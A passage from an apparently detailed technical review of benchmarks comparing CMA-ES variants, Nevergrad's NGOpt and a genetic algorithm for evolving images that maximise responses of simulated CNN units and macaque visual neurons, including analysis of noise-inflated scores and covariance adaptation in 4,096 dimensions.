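
$$\tilde r = \max\bigl(0,\; (1 + \alpha\varepsilon)\,r\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,1),$$

with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.2 or 0.5. The standard deviation is therefore a fixed fraction of the response. A Poisson neuron has the same ratio of mean to standard deviation as the low-noise condition when it fires 25 spikes on average, and the same ratio as the high-noise condition when it fires four. The low level is thus close to the noise in the 2020 XDream tests, where a good stimulus produced about 20 spikes. A Poisson neuron's responses become relatively more reliable as its firing rises, however, and that doesn't happen here. An optimiser that has found a very good image still gets readings that are off by half.

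According to the article, each optimiser ran three times per condition, for a total of 1,500 runs. That comes to 50 runs for each combination of layer and noise level. Since 50 isn't a multiple of three, the number of units or repetitions must have varied somewhere.

The score is the highest activation in a run divided by the highest that any optimiser reached for the same unit. The project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, explains that the score is relative because these units have no obvious upper bound. A score of 0.7 therefore means that the run reached 70% of the best activation found for that unit, which may itself be well below the unit's maximum.

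The table gives the article's mean scores and running times. The two middle columns are averages over the ten layers, calculated from the article's layer-by-layer results.

| Optimiser | Mean score, all conditions | No noise | High noise | Seconds per run, AlexNet | Seconds per run, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 0.700 | 0.654 | 0.788 | 104.5 | 126.1 |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.677 | 0.625 | 0.762 | 23.0 | 45.5 |
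| SQPCMA | 0.352 | 0.318 | 0.398 | 118.6 | 129.6 |
| TwoPointsDE | 0.340 | 0.294 | 0.409 | 16.8 | 39.3 |
| NGOpt | 0.328 | 0.281 | 0.396 | 48.8 | 69.2 |
| DE (differential evolution) | 0.327 | 0.286 | 0.392 | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| ES (a simpler evolution strategy) | 0.289 | 0.228 | 0.367 | 16.2 | 38.9 |
| OnePlusOne | 0.181 | 0.127 | 0.243 | 16.8 | 38.3 |
| RescaledCMA | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 107.1 | 133.5 |
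| TBPSA | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 17.5 | 38.5 |
| Random search | 0.139 | 0.113 | 0.176 | 17.6 | 38.5 |
| Particle swarm | 0.133 | 0.110 | 0.166 | 435.4 | 454.3 |

CMA and DiagonalCMA took the first two places in all 30 combinations of layer and noise level. Their lead was smallest in the first stage of ResNet50, where the noise-free scores were 0.478 for CMA and 0.359 for the best optimiser outside the top two. In AlexNet's output layer the corresponding scores were 0.814 and 0.334. Weak optimisers can apparently perform adequately on units that respond to simple patterns, but not on units that need a particular combination of features.

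CMA's lead over DiagonalCMA is much less certain. CMA was ahead in 24 of the 30 combinations, and Wang and Ponce report $t = 3.80$ and $p = 1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for the difference of 0.023. Their test treats all 1,500 runs as independent, although many are repeats on the same unit. This might matter for such a small difference, but it hardly matters for the gap between CMA and the other ten optimisers, where $t$ exceeds 60.

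The running times include the generator and the network, which together account for nearly all of random search's 17.6 seconds on AlexNet. CMA's own computation therefore took about 87 seconds per run, or 29 milliseconds per image. A monkey experiment spends 250 milliseconds on each image, so the extra time is acceptable in a laboratory. It matters more when running the search on thousands of artificial units, where DiagonalCMA would be a better choice.

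### Why several optimisers did badly

TBPSA (test-based population-size adaptation) had the same average score as random search, to three decimals, because it never made an update. The algorithm copes with noise by averaging over large populations, and by default its first population is four times the number of dimensions, which is 16,384 codes here. The run ended after 3,000. Until its first update, TBPSA draws codes from an almost fixed Gaussian around its starting point, as random search does.

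CMA-ES depends heavily on its starting scale. RescaledCMA, which is CMA run at a different scale, scored 0.159, compared with 0.700 for CMA. In AlexNet's conv5, without noise, RescaledCMA reached only 0.014, while random search reached 0.064. A scale that is far too small would explain this, because the search would spend its whole budget close to the starting point. CMA-ES therefore won only with a suitable initial spread.

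SQPCMA is a small portfolio that divides its evaluations between CMA and sequential quadratic programming (SQP), a method that builds a local model of the function from its slopes. Without gradients, SQP has to estimate the slope along each axis separately, and doing this for 4,096 axes takes more evaluations than the whole budget allows. The evaluations given to SQP were therefore probably wasted. SQPCMA scored half as much as CMA alone, as you would expect from a portfolio when one member is still improving and the other contributes nothing.

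OnePlusOne did only slightly better than random search in the noise-free runs. It never averages candidates, so each accepted step is mostly random displacement. The particle swarm's failure is harder to explain. The algorithm keeps positions that scored high by luck, but that can't be the main cause, because the swarm did no better without noise.

### What NGOpt selected

NGOpt is meant to avoid these problems by choosing a suitable algorithm based on the task's properties. It scored less than half as much as either CMA or DiagonalCMA, although both were available to it.

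NGOpt most likely selected differential evolution (DE). Its average score differs from DE's by 0.001. Across the 30 combinations of layer and noise level, the two scores differ by at most 0.031 in 29 and by no more than 0.054 in the other. The scores alone would be weak evidence, since TwoPointsDE also scored close to DE, but its running time was very different. On AlexNet, NGOpt took 48.8 seconds and DE 47.9, while TwoPointsDE took 16.8 and no other optimiser took between 23 and 104. The standard deviations of NGOpt's and DE's running times also match, at 4.8 seconds each on AlexNet. If NGOpt had switched to another algorithm in the noisy runs, its times would probably have varied more.

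This is an inference from the results, and the selection rules published at the time seem at first to contradict it. *Black-Box Optimization Revisited* (Meunier, Rakotoarison and colleagues, 2020) describes NGOpt8, which extends an earlier selector called Shiwa. NGOpt8 applies the first rule that fits the number and type of variables, the budget, the number of candidates that can be evaluated at once, and whether there is noise (though not how much). When evaluations are made one at a time, it chooses the (1+1) evolution strategy for every problem with more than 30 dimensions and a budget below 30 times the dimension. That limit would be 122,880 images here, far above the budget of 3,000. Shiwa, introduced in *Versatile Black-Box Optimization* (2020), has a branch with the same budget limit.

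But NGOpt can't have run the (1+1) strategy in this benchmark, because OnePlusOne scored 0.181 and finished in about a third of NGOpt's time on AlexNet.

The number of workers probably resolves the contradiction. A Nevergrad user states how many candidates the optimiser should expect to have under evaluation at once, and the rule for the (1+1) strategy applies only if that number is one. The rules that Meunier and colleagues print don't cover the case of a few workers, for which they refer the reader to the source code. In several successive versions of that code, NGOpt uses differential evolution for any noise-free continuous problem with more than 2,000 dimensions, as long as the number of workers is above one and no more than a fifth of the budget. With 4,096 dimensions and 3,000 images, the choices are these:

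| What the user declares | What NGOpt8 runs |
|---|---|
| No noise, 1 worker | (1+1) evolution strategy |
| No noise, 2 to 600 workers | Differential evolution |
| No noise, more than 600 workers | MetaTuneRecentering, a method for choosing many points at once |
| Noise, any number of workers | A progressive method that starts with a coarse version of the problem |

None of these is CMA. The second row fits the benchmark, but Wang and Ponce don't report the number of workers. They processed the images one at a time, so one worker would be a natural setting, though Nevergrad doesn't require the number of workers to match the number of images processed at once. The evidence that NGOpt ran DE is therefore strong, but how it came to do so is less certain.

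The table also implies that the function was probably not declared noisy when NGOpt was run. Nevergrad treats a function as deterministic unless the user declares it noisy, and that declaration would have led to a different algorithm.

If this account is right, declaring a single worker would have cut NGOpt's score from about 0.33 to about 0.18 on the same units. A larger budget could have helped it a great deal. Meunier and colleagues list a sequence for more than 6,000 evaluations, made one at a time, that uses CMA for the first half of the budget and Powell's method, which searches along one direction after another, for the second. With the 10,000 images of the longest monkey experiments, NGOpt might have spent 5,000 on CMA, the algorithm that won this comparison.

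A selector's designer could reasonably assign high-dimensional problems to differential evolution on the basis of benchmark results. Meunier and colleagues note that it is a key component of all the winning entries in competitions based on LSGO, a set of test problems with 1,000 or more variables. Success on those problems depends largely on working out which groups of variables can be optimised separately. Evolution strategies do best on the better-known BBOB tests, but most of those have 40 variables or fewer. Maximising a neuron's activation through an image generator is a different kind of problem, however, and the budget is smaller than the number of dimensions.

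Trajanov, Nikolikj and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Nevergrad's Algorithm Selection Wizard NGOpt through Automated Algorithm Configuration* that Nevergrad's developers have since kept refining the rules by hand and replacing algorithms as new test results come in. Trajanov and colleagues' own variant, NGTuned, keeps the rules but replaces every use of CMA inside NGOpt with a version whose settings they tuned automatically. For an unbounded problem with 3,000 evaluations, this tuned CMA uses a full covariance matrix and an initial scale of 0.36 with up to 20 workers, and a diagonal matrix and a scale of 0.89 with more than 20.

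This tuning would not have helped NGOpt in the benchmark, because it has no effect when the selector chooses differential evolution. Trajanov and colleagues also tuned the general-purpose settings on problems with 2 to 50 dimensions. A smaller initial scale may work well on those problems but poorly on 4,096-dimensional codes, as RescaledCMA's result suggests.

Facebook Research's current documentation, *How to perform optimization*, no longer puts NGOpt first among its suggestions. It now recommends a newer selector, NgIohTuned, as a good default, under the heading "questionable rules of thumb". The 0.328 in the benchmark is weak evidence of how NgIohTuned would perform. It may not even hold for the next release of the same software, because the benchmark's code repository, *Activation Maximization Optimizer Development*, specifies Nevergrad 0.4.2.post5 and warns that version 0.4.3 appears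 to change the default behaviour.

### How noisy readings inflated the scores

In the first stage of ResNet50, CMA's score rose from 0.478 without noise to 0.599 with low noise and 0.809 with high noise. Noise can't plausibly have made the search that much better.

This results from how the runs were scored. Wang and Ponce could not record the true activation separately through Nevergrad's interface, so they recorded the noisy reading that the optimiser received. The score for a run is the highest such reading, which is usually high in large part because of chance noise.

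Suppose that all 3,000 images in a run have the same true response $r$. The highest of 3,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.54 on average. At noise level 0.5, the highest reading will then average

$$r\,(1 + 0.5 \times 3.54) = 2.77\,r ,$$

so the recorded score is nearly three times the true one. At noise level 0.2 the factor is 1.71. In a real search the early images are much weaker than the late ones, so fewer readings compete for the maximum. If only 300 images come close to the best response, the factor at high noise is 2.44, and with 30 images it is 2.02.

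Random search gives a direct check on how much noise inflates the recorded scores. It doesn't use scores to choose codes, so its true results must be the same at every noise level, apart from chance. Yet its recorded average rose from 0.113 without noise to 0.176 at high noise, an inflation of 56%. Taking the best of four or five noisy readings of a single image would inflate the score by about as much, which makes sense because random search rarely draws more than a few good codes.

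The normalisation spreads the problem to the noise-free runs. Wang and Ponce divided every score by the unit's highest reading across all algorithms and repetitions, and that reading would usually have come from a noisy run. CMA's 0.478 therefore probably means that the divisor was about twice as high as any true activation, not that some other search found an image twice as good.

Noise can change the ranking of the optimisers, because the factor by which it inflates a score depends on how many images the search shows near its best level. Wang and Ponce acknowledge the noisy scores in the caption to their results but maintain that the ranking is unaffected, which would be true if noise inflated every score by the same factor. Suppose one optimiser reaches a true response of 100 but shows only ten images near that level, while another reaches 80 and shows a thousand images near that level.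 At high noise, their highest readings will average about 177 and 210, so the weaker optimiser will appear to win.

Something similar may have happened near the bottom of the table. OnePlusOne's average score nearly doubled from no noise to high noise, a larger rise than random search's. OnePlusOne always samples around a single parent, so it can collect many readings of similar images. It ranked below RescaledCMA without noise but above it in the overall average. Noise may also have harmed RescaledCMA's performance, and the recorded scores can't separate the two effects.

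The main result still holds. Readings in the noise-free runs are exact, and the inflated divisors are the same for every optimiser tested on a given unit. In those runs, CMA scored 2.06 times as much as SQPCMA, the best optimiser outside the CMA-ES family proper. At high noise, it scored 1.93 times as much as the best optimiser outside that family. Wang and Ponce describe the performance gaps as larger at higher noise, which is correct for the differences between scores. But inflation multiplies scores, so the ratio, which fell slightly, is the better measure.

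Wang and Ponce tested the top two optimisers, CMA and DiagonalCMA, again in a second benchmark, where they recorded the true activation of every image. The table shows how the two rank at high noise in the five AlexNet layers common to both benchmarks.

| AlexNet layer | CMA, noisy score | DiagonalCMA, noisy score | CMA, true score | DiagonalCMA, true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.792 | 0.751 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
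| conv3 | 0.822 | 0.762 | 0.492 | 0.526 |
| conv5 | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.429 | 0.464 |
| fc7 | 0.749 | 0.739 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| fc8 | 0.744 | 0.695 | 0.319 | 0.324 |

CMA leads in every layer on the noisy scores, and DiagonalCMA leads in every layer on the true scores, though by very little in fc7 and fc8.

We can also use the true scores to estimate roughly how much noise inflated the noisy ones. In conv2, CMA's noisy score at high noise was 1.34 times its noise-free score, while its true score in the second benchmark fell to 0.71 of the noise-free value. If noise lowered the true score by the same proportion in both benchmarks, it inflated the first score by a factor of $1.34/0.71$, or 1.89. The factors for the other four layers are between 1.87 and 2.10, close to what picking the best of 30 similar images would produce.

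Inflation may not fully explain the reversal. In the second benchmark, Wang and Ponce ran both algorithms directly from the pycma library instead of through Nevergrad, and the settings may have differed. Even without noise, the two benchmarks rank the algorithms differently in conv2 and conv3. In conv5, fc7 and fc8, CMA did better in both benchmarks without noise. The rankings differ from the low noise level upwards in conv5 and fc7, and only at the high level in fc8. CMA's 0.023 lead over DiagonalCMA is therefore no reason to prefer it for a noisy neuron.

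## CMA-ES against the genetic algorithm, in simulated units and in monkeys

CMA-ES won the first benchmark, but the twelve optimisers tested didn't include the genetic algorithm that Ponce and colleagues had used on monkeys. A laboratory using that algorithm still couldn't tell whether to replace it. Wang and Ponce then compared the two in a second simulated benchmark and then on living neurons. CMA-ES outperformed the genetic algorithm by about two thirds in simulation and by 44% in monkeys.

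### The second benchmark

Wang and Ponce took ten units from each of seven AlexNet layers, from conv2 to fc8, and used the same three noise levels as before. Each optimiser ran five times on every unit at every noise level, which makes 1,050 runs per optimiser. Each run had 75 generations of 40 images, again 3,000 images in total. The genetic algorithm used the code and settings of Ponce and colleagues. Wang and Ponce compared it with CMA and DiagonalCMA from the pycma library, and with their own implementation of CholeskyCMA, which had a tuned initial step size.

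The optimisers still worked from noisy readings, but a run's score is the highest noise-free activation among its images, divided by the highest that any run reached on the same unit. This slightly overstates performance at the noisy levels, because the score uses the run's best image even if an experimenter would have picked a different one from the noisy readings.

The table gives the average scores. The columns for the separate noise levels are averages over the seven layers, calculated from the layer-by-layer results.

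| Optimiser | No noise | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.5 | All runs | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.370 | 0.341 | 0.289 | 0.333 | 16.6 |
| CholeskyCMA | 0.726 | 0.518 | 0.424 | 0.556 | 42.4 |
| CMA | 0.724 | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.547 | 97.0 |
| DiagonalCMA | 0.700 | 0.556 | 0.434 | 0.563 | 6.6 |

The genetic algorithm came last in all 21 combinations of layer and noise level. In all seven layers, each of the three versions of CMA-ES scored higher at the highest noise level than the genetic algorithm did with no noise. On these units, switching to CMA-ES would therefore have helped more than removing the noise from the responses.

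In their abstract, Wang and Ponce say that "CMA" surpassed the genetic algorithm by 66% in silico. The averages show that this figure is for CholeskyCMA, which scored 1.67 times as high as the genetic algorithm. The original CMA scored 1.64 times as high, and DiagonalCMA 1.69 times. The ratios they report for each noise level are also CholeskyCMA's: 196% of the genetic algorithm's score without noise, 152% at noise 0.2 and 146% at noise 0.5. The original CMA's ratios were 196%, 150% and 140%, and DiagonalCMA's were 189%, 163% and 150%. All three versions beat the genetic algorithm, but a reader who installs the standard CMA can expect slightly less than the published figures at high noise.

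Averaged over all conditions, the three versions did not differ significantly ($p = 0.18$), but DiagonalCMA ran about fifteen times as fast as the original. All running times were lower than in the first benchmark, partly because the generator and network now processed images in batches of 40.

Even the original CMA took only 1.3 seconds per generation, including the time to generate and score the images. Showing 40 images to a monkey takes ten seconds, so any of the three would be fast enough for a laboratory with similar hardware.

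### Noise narrows the lead

Noise lowered every optimiser's score, but it lowered CMA-ES's more than the genetic algorithm's. At the highest noise level, the genetic algorithm scored 22% lower than it did without noise, while the three versions of CMA-ES scored 38% to 44% lower.

Because the simulated noise grows with the response, good images are hard to tell apart. Suppose two images have true activations of 105 and 95. At a noise level of 0.2, the better image gets the higher reading about 64% of the time. At 0.5, this falls to 56%, and many of the images that CMA-ES averages are ranked wrongly.

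Wang and Ponce don't explain why the genetic algorithm lost less. It may be partly because the algorithm scores its ten best codes again in each generation, so a run of 75 generations contains only 2,260 different codes, compared with 3,000 for CMA-ES. The 740 repeats help to weed out codes that scored well only because of noise, though they are wasted when there is no noise. The genetic algorithm also made slower progress without noise, so it had less progress to lose.

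Noise also favoured the genetic algorithm in the XDream tests of 2020, where both gradient estimators lost their lead over it in the late layers. Noise reduced CMA-ES's lead too, but that lead had been so large that CMA-ES still did better than the genetic algorithm. The two studies used different genetic algorithm settings and types of noise, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

The results don't suggest that still more noise would reverse the ranking here too. Raising the noise from 0.2 to 0.5 only reduced CholeskyCMA's ratio from 152% to 146%. A noise level of 0.5 is already equivalent to a Poisson neuron that fires four spikes on average, and an experimenter with a much noisier cell would probably look for a less noisy one.

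### The effect of layer

The next table gives the noise-free scores by layer. The last two columns show the ratio of CholeskyCMA's score to the genetic algorithm's, first without noise and then at the highest noise level.

| Layer | Genetic algorithm | CholeskyCMA | CMA | DiagonalCMA | Ratio, no noise | Ratio, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 0.525 | 0.838 | 0.770 | 0.823 | 1.60 | 1.39 |
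| conv3 | 0.443 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.812 | 1.79 | 1.52 |
| conv4 | 0.378 | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.728 | 2.01 | 1.49 |
| conv5 | 0.372 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.760 | 2.03 | 1.53 |
| fc6 | 0.244 | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.519 | 2.34 | 1.54 |
| fc7 | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.706 | 0.659 | 2.07 | 1.36 |
| fc8 | 0.308 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.600 | 2.28 | 1.44 |

Without noise, CMA-ES's advantage over the genetic algorithm is larger in deep layers than in early ones. Xiao and Kreiman also found that their genetic algorithm did worst against its competitors in late layers. At high noise, the ratio between CMA-ES and the genetic algorithm stays around 1.4 to 1.5 throughout the network.

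The best version of CMA-ES also depends on the layer's depth. Without noise, DiagonalCMA beat the original CMA in conv2, conv3 and conv4 but lost to it from conv5 onwards, scoring very slightly lower in conv5 and 18% lower in fc8. Wang and Ponce suggest that DiagonalCMA's simpler model of the search space suits early units, which are sensitive to fewer directions in that space.

This interaction was highly significant in a linear model of all 3,150 CMA-ES runs ($F = 14.98$, $p = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$). As in the first benchmark, the test treats repeated runs on the same unit as independent, and the model's sums of squares show how large the effects are better than the p-value does. Noise accounts for about 34% of the variation in scores and layer for about 15%. The choice of CMA-ES version accounts for less than 1%, even including its interactions with layer and noise.

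DiagonalCMA's weakness in deep layers also appears mostly in simulations without noise. At noise 0.2 it scored highest of the three versions in every layer except fc8, with 0.429 in fc6 against 0.370 for the original CMA. At noise 0.5 it fell behind CholeskyCMA in fc6 (0.276 against 0.309), but the three versions were nearly level in fc7 and fc8. Real neurons are always noisy, so these simulations give little reason to avoid DiagonalCMA, even in IT cortex.

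### The comparison in monkeys

Wang and Ponce chose CholeskyCMA for the monkey experiments because its speed and performance were both good across noise levels and layers. That was a sensible choice, though DiagonalCMA had a slightly higher average score and was more than six times as fast. Nobody appears to have compared the two on real neurons.

Rose and colleagues, from the same laboratory, had already used CMA-ES in 264 experiments on two monkeys for *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, published the year before. The new comparison followed the same recording procedure, so its purpose was more to measure how much CMA-ES improves on the genetic algorithm than to find out whether it works in an animal.

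Two macaques had permanently implanted electrode arrays in V1 (near its border with V2), V4 and the posterior part of IT. At the start of a session, the experimenters flashed an image at different positions on the screen to find the receptive field, the part of the visual field to which a site responds. They picked one responsive site, either a single neuron or a small group of neighbouring cells, and centred all the images on its receptive field. The first generation was 40 texture images converted into codes for the generator. The search then continued for 20 to 80 rounds, until the response levelled off or clearly wasn't rising.

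Both optimisers searched during the same session, with their images interleaved, and each learned only from the responses to its own images. If they had run one after the other, any change in the recording would have looked like a difference between algorithms. An electrode can shift slightly and pick up different cells, the monkey can become tired or less attentive, and the neurons can adapt.

In Rose and colleagues' experiments, the response to a fixed set of reference images fell over a session by a median of 2 to 7 spikes per second, depending on the animal and the brain area, a fall they attributed to adaptation. An optimiser that ran second would have started with a less responsive site. Interleaving the two optimisers exposes both to the same decline.

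The drawback is that the two optimisers have to share the available time. If each proposes 40 images per round, as in the simulations, each gets 800 to 3,200 images over 20 to 80 rounds, and the monkey has to watch twice that number.

Wang and Ponce ran 14 sessions and excluded two in which neither optimiser significantly raised firing between the first two generations and the last two ($p < 0.001$). This rule treats the optimisers equally, because a session counted if either one succeeded, but it limits the result to sites where at least one of them works.

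Wang and Ponce divided the firing rates in each of the remaining 12 sessions by the highest average rate that CholeskyCMA reached in any generation of that session. In the final generation, CholeskyCMA averaged 0.908 on this scale (standard error 0.018) and the genetic algorithm averaged 0.628 (standard error 0.045). A paired t-test gives $t = 6.69$ with 11 degrees of freedom ($p = 3.4 \times 10^{-5}$). They report this as a 44% advantage for CholeskyCMA.

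With so few sessions, the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The t-value implies a standard error of 0.042 for the difference of 0.280, and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.37. If we take CholeskyCMA's 0.908 as fixed, its advantage over the genetic algorithm could be from about 26% to 69%. The difference is nearly twice its standard deviation between sessions, which suggests that CholeskyCMA finished ahead in almost all of them. The project page, *Develop High-Performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuronal Control*, also describes the advantage as consistent.

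### How to read the 44%

Dividing by CholeskyCMA's own peak means that CholeskyCMA can't score above 1 and will usually finish close to 1 if its response has levelled off. The genetic algorithm's scores aren't constrained in this way. This probably explains part of the difference between the standard errors, so we can't conclude from them that CholeskyCMA is more dependable. But the scale doesn't favour either optimiser within a session, since both rates are divided by the same number.

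Most neurons fire a little without any stimulus, so the percentage also depends on whether this baseline rate is subtracted. Suppose a site has a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a peak of 100. The two averages would then correspond to 90.8 and 62.8 spikes per second, a difference of about 45%. Subtracting the baseline would leave 70.8 and 42.8, a difference of 65%. Wang and Ponce subtract the baseline when they plot the raw rates, but they don't mention doing so for the normalised ones. If they didn't, 44% understates the advantage in the response to the images.

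They point out that 44% is close to the 46% that CholeskyCMA gained in the high-noise simulations. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because the two scores are measured differently. The simulated score is that of the best single image in the whole run, whereas the monkey score is the average over the final generation. An optimiser that spreads its samples widely loses more on the average than on the best image.

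The simulated advantage also barely depends on the noise level within the relevant range. In the 150-millisecond counting window, a site firing between about 27 and 167 spikes per second produces 4 to 25 spikes. If the spikes follow a Poisson process, the noise in those counts lies between the two simulated noise levels, where the advantage is 46% to 52%. The simulations would therefore have predicted about the same result for most usable sites. They did at least predict the approximate size of the advantage, which gives some support for using artificial units to choose algorithms for experiments on the brain.

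The twelve sessions, spread over two animals and three brain areas, average two per combination. This is too few to tell whether the advantage grows from V1 to IT, as it does with depth in the noise-free simulations. Sessions from the same array also aren't fully independent, and two monkeys are few to generalise from, though that number is normal for this kind of research.

The comparison also tested only one version of CMA-ES against one genetic algorithm, whose settings Ponce and colleagues had chosen in 2019 without extensive tuning. It did not include the genetic algorithm that Xiao and Kreiman tuned, which had stronger selection and a smaller population. The monkey experiment therefore supports choosing CholeskyCMA over the 2019 genetic algorithm, but it can't show that every genetic algorithm would lose by a similar margin.

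The genetic algorithm may also have still been improving when some sessions ended. In that case the 44% would partly measure speed, and the gap could shrink in longer sessions. Most laboratories need speed more, because a session lasts only as long as the monkey cooperates.

### Later experiments on living neurons

These 12 sessions still seem to be the only direct comparison of CMA-ES with a genetic algorithm on living neurons. Later work has used CMA-ES as an established tool. For example, Wang and Ponce's *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) uses the search only to find a starting point. The experimenters optimised images for a site until its response converged, then measured how the response changed across the surrounding images.

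*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, March 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. It has the same interleaved design, but the two searches in each session use different image generators, and both use CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce recorded 170 such pairs and kept 154. The larger sample is useful for comparing generators, but it can't show how a genetic algorithm would have done on the same sites.

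Some searches in that study used a second optimiser, HessianCMA, a version of CMA-ES restricted to the roughly 500 directions in the code space that change the image most. It builds on *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021), which found that a small fraction of the directions account for most of the visible change in a generator's images. According to the 2026 article, the restriction makes the search more efficient without changing its outcome. The methods section gives no numbers for this, and both algorithms belong to the CMA-ES family.

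Other laboratories have also automated the search for effective stimuli, but on problems too different to help here. *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments* describes a search for the moving patterns that drive neurons most strongly in larval zebrafish. Each eye can be shown 24 directions of motion, which gives 576 combinations. Testing them all three times would take nearly ten hours for a single imaging plane, so a selective search makes sense. But choosing from 576 known stimuli is much easier than searching a space of 4,096 dimensions.

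Success rates from separate studies would give the opposite ranking, but they are a poor substitute for the missing direct comparisons. The genetic algorithm raised firing significantly in 45 of 46 experiments in IT in 2019. With CMA-ES, Rose and colleagues succeeded in 71% of IT experiments in one monkey and 83% in the other. In the 2026 study, CMA-ES with the same type of generator succeeded at 67 of 106 sites in posterior IT, but at all 10 sites in V1 and 37 of 38 in V4.

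But the studies also differed in their animals, recording sites and criteria for success. Rose and colleagues tested every site on their arrays at least once, whether or not it responded well to images, and excluded only 12 poorly responsive experiments from their success rates. The 2019 experiments could run for up to 250 generations, while those of 2026 stopped after 10 to 60. A success rate also counts a small but reliable rise the same as a large one, so an optimiser could succeed more often and still find images that evoke weaker responses. The 12 interleaved sessions avoid these problems because both optimisers worked on the same site at the same time. They are therefore better evidence for choosing between the two than the hundreds of experiments that used only one.

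## What made CMA-ES work in 4,096 dimensions

Wang and Ponce found that the covariance matrix, which gives CMA-ES its name, hardly changed in the simulated runs where CMA-ES beat the genetic algorithm. They concluded that CMA-ES succeeds because it searches along informative directions and because its steps shrink at a suitable rate. Their evidence that the covariance matrix doesn't explain the win is strong, but their evidence for the alternative is weaker, because much of what they measured also appears when the scores are pure noise.

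### A matrix that stays almost round

Two learning rates, $c_1$ and $c_\mu$, set how much of the old matrix each generation replaces. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen gives these defaults:

$$c_1 = \frac{2}{(d+1.3)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad c_\mu = \frac{2\,(\mu_{\text{eff}} - 2 + 1/\mu_{\text{eff}})}{(d+2)^2 + \mu_{\text{eff}}} .$$

With 40 codes per generation, the default weights give $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 11.3$. The table gives the rates for the 4,096-dimensional codes and for a much smaller space.

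| | $d = 4{,}096$ | $d = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.20 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $c_\mu$ | $1.12 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.11 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Sum | $1.24 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.23 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Sum × 75 generations | 0.000093 | 0.092 |
| Generations needed to replace 63% of the matrix | about 810,000 | about 810 |

Because the rates scale as $1/d^2$, multiplying the dimension by 32 divides them by about 1,000. In a 75-generation run, the algorithm replaces about 9% of the matrix in 128 dimensions but less than 0.01% in 4,096. Replacing most of it in 4,096 dimensions would take 32 million images, or about three months of continuous viewing at four images per second.

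Raising the rates wouldn't help much. Hansen calls the $1/d^2$ rule rather conservative in high dimensions, but says a rate of $\mu_{\text{eff}}/d^{1.5}$ is slightly beyond the limit of stability. Even that rate would replace only 0.3% of the matrix in 75 generations.

*Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (Akimoto and Hansen, 2019) treats the change per generation as insignificant when $c_1 + c_\mu$ is at most $1/(20d)$. This sum is a tenth of the threshold in 4,096 dimensions and three times the threshold in 128.

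Wang and Ponce calculated the condition number of the matrices from the last generation of 175 runs per optimiser. The condition number is the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest, so a perfectly round cloud has a condition number of 1.

| Optimiser | Condition number | Widest spread compared with narrowest |
|---|---|---|
| CholeskyCMA | 1.0002 | 0.01% wider |
| CMA | 1.003 | 0.14% wider |
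| DiagonalCMA | 1.12 | 6% wider |

The stretch measured for the original CMA, 0.0027, is about what the formulas imply. A single direction can stretch by more than you would expect from the learning rate alone, because vectors in 4,096 dimensions are long. If the search moves at random, the term $c_1 \lVert p_c \rVert^2$ adds up to 0.0026 over 75 generations. In 128 dimensions the same sum is 0.91, which would be enough to change the cloud's shape within a session, even if it were spread over several directions.

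The covariance matrices were also far from the best shape for the landscape. On a quadratic landscape, the best covariance matrix is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Wang and Ponce estimated the Hessian for 40 AlexNet units and found that its eigenvalues spanned four to nine orders of magnitude, so an ideal cloud would have a condition number of at least 10,000. By that standard, even DiagonalCMA's cloud was round, and the original CMA's extra running time brought almost no benefit over sampling from a sphere.

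### Does a diagonal matrix suit early layers?

Wang and Ponce use those Hessians to explain why DiagonalCMA did better in early layers than in deep ones. They took five units from each of AlexNet's eight layers, used CholeskyCMA to find a peak for each unit, and computed the Hessian's 2,000 largest eigenvalues at that peak. The eigenvalues dropped steeply in conv1, more gradually from conv2 to conv5, and slowly in the three fully connected layers.

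A steep drop means that only a few directions matter to the unit, so its peaks are easy to find and an optimiser can do well with a rough model of the landscape. A deep unit responds to changes in hundreds or thousands of directions, and the search has to adjust all of them together. These directions may not line up with the components of the code, and if they don't, the landscape is tilted in a way that a diagonal matrix can't represent. Akimoto and Hansen report that diagonal versions of CMA-ES become much slower on tilted landscapes with very uneven curvature.

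The explanation is reasonable in principle, but the measured effect looks too small to support it. Wang and Ponce also measured the matrix's relative distance from the identity, from which we can calculate that a typical variance in DiagonalCMA differed from 1 by only about 1.3%. Such a slight change of shape seems unlikely to have lowered the score in fc8 by 18%. Some other difference between the two programs' defaults seems at least as likely a cause, and Wang and Ponce offer the layer explanation only as a possibility.

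### Search paths that resemble random walks

Since the cloud stays round, the success must come from how its centre moves. Wang and Ponce took the mean code of each generation and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component explained more than 60% of the variance in a typical path, and the first five explained nearly 90%. Along each component, the search traced a cosine wave, with half a cycle on the first, a full cycle on the second, and so on.

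It would be easy to conclude that the optimiser had found five important directions. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a random walk with no goal produces the same picture when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. In a long walk, component $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

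$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

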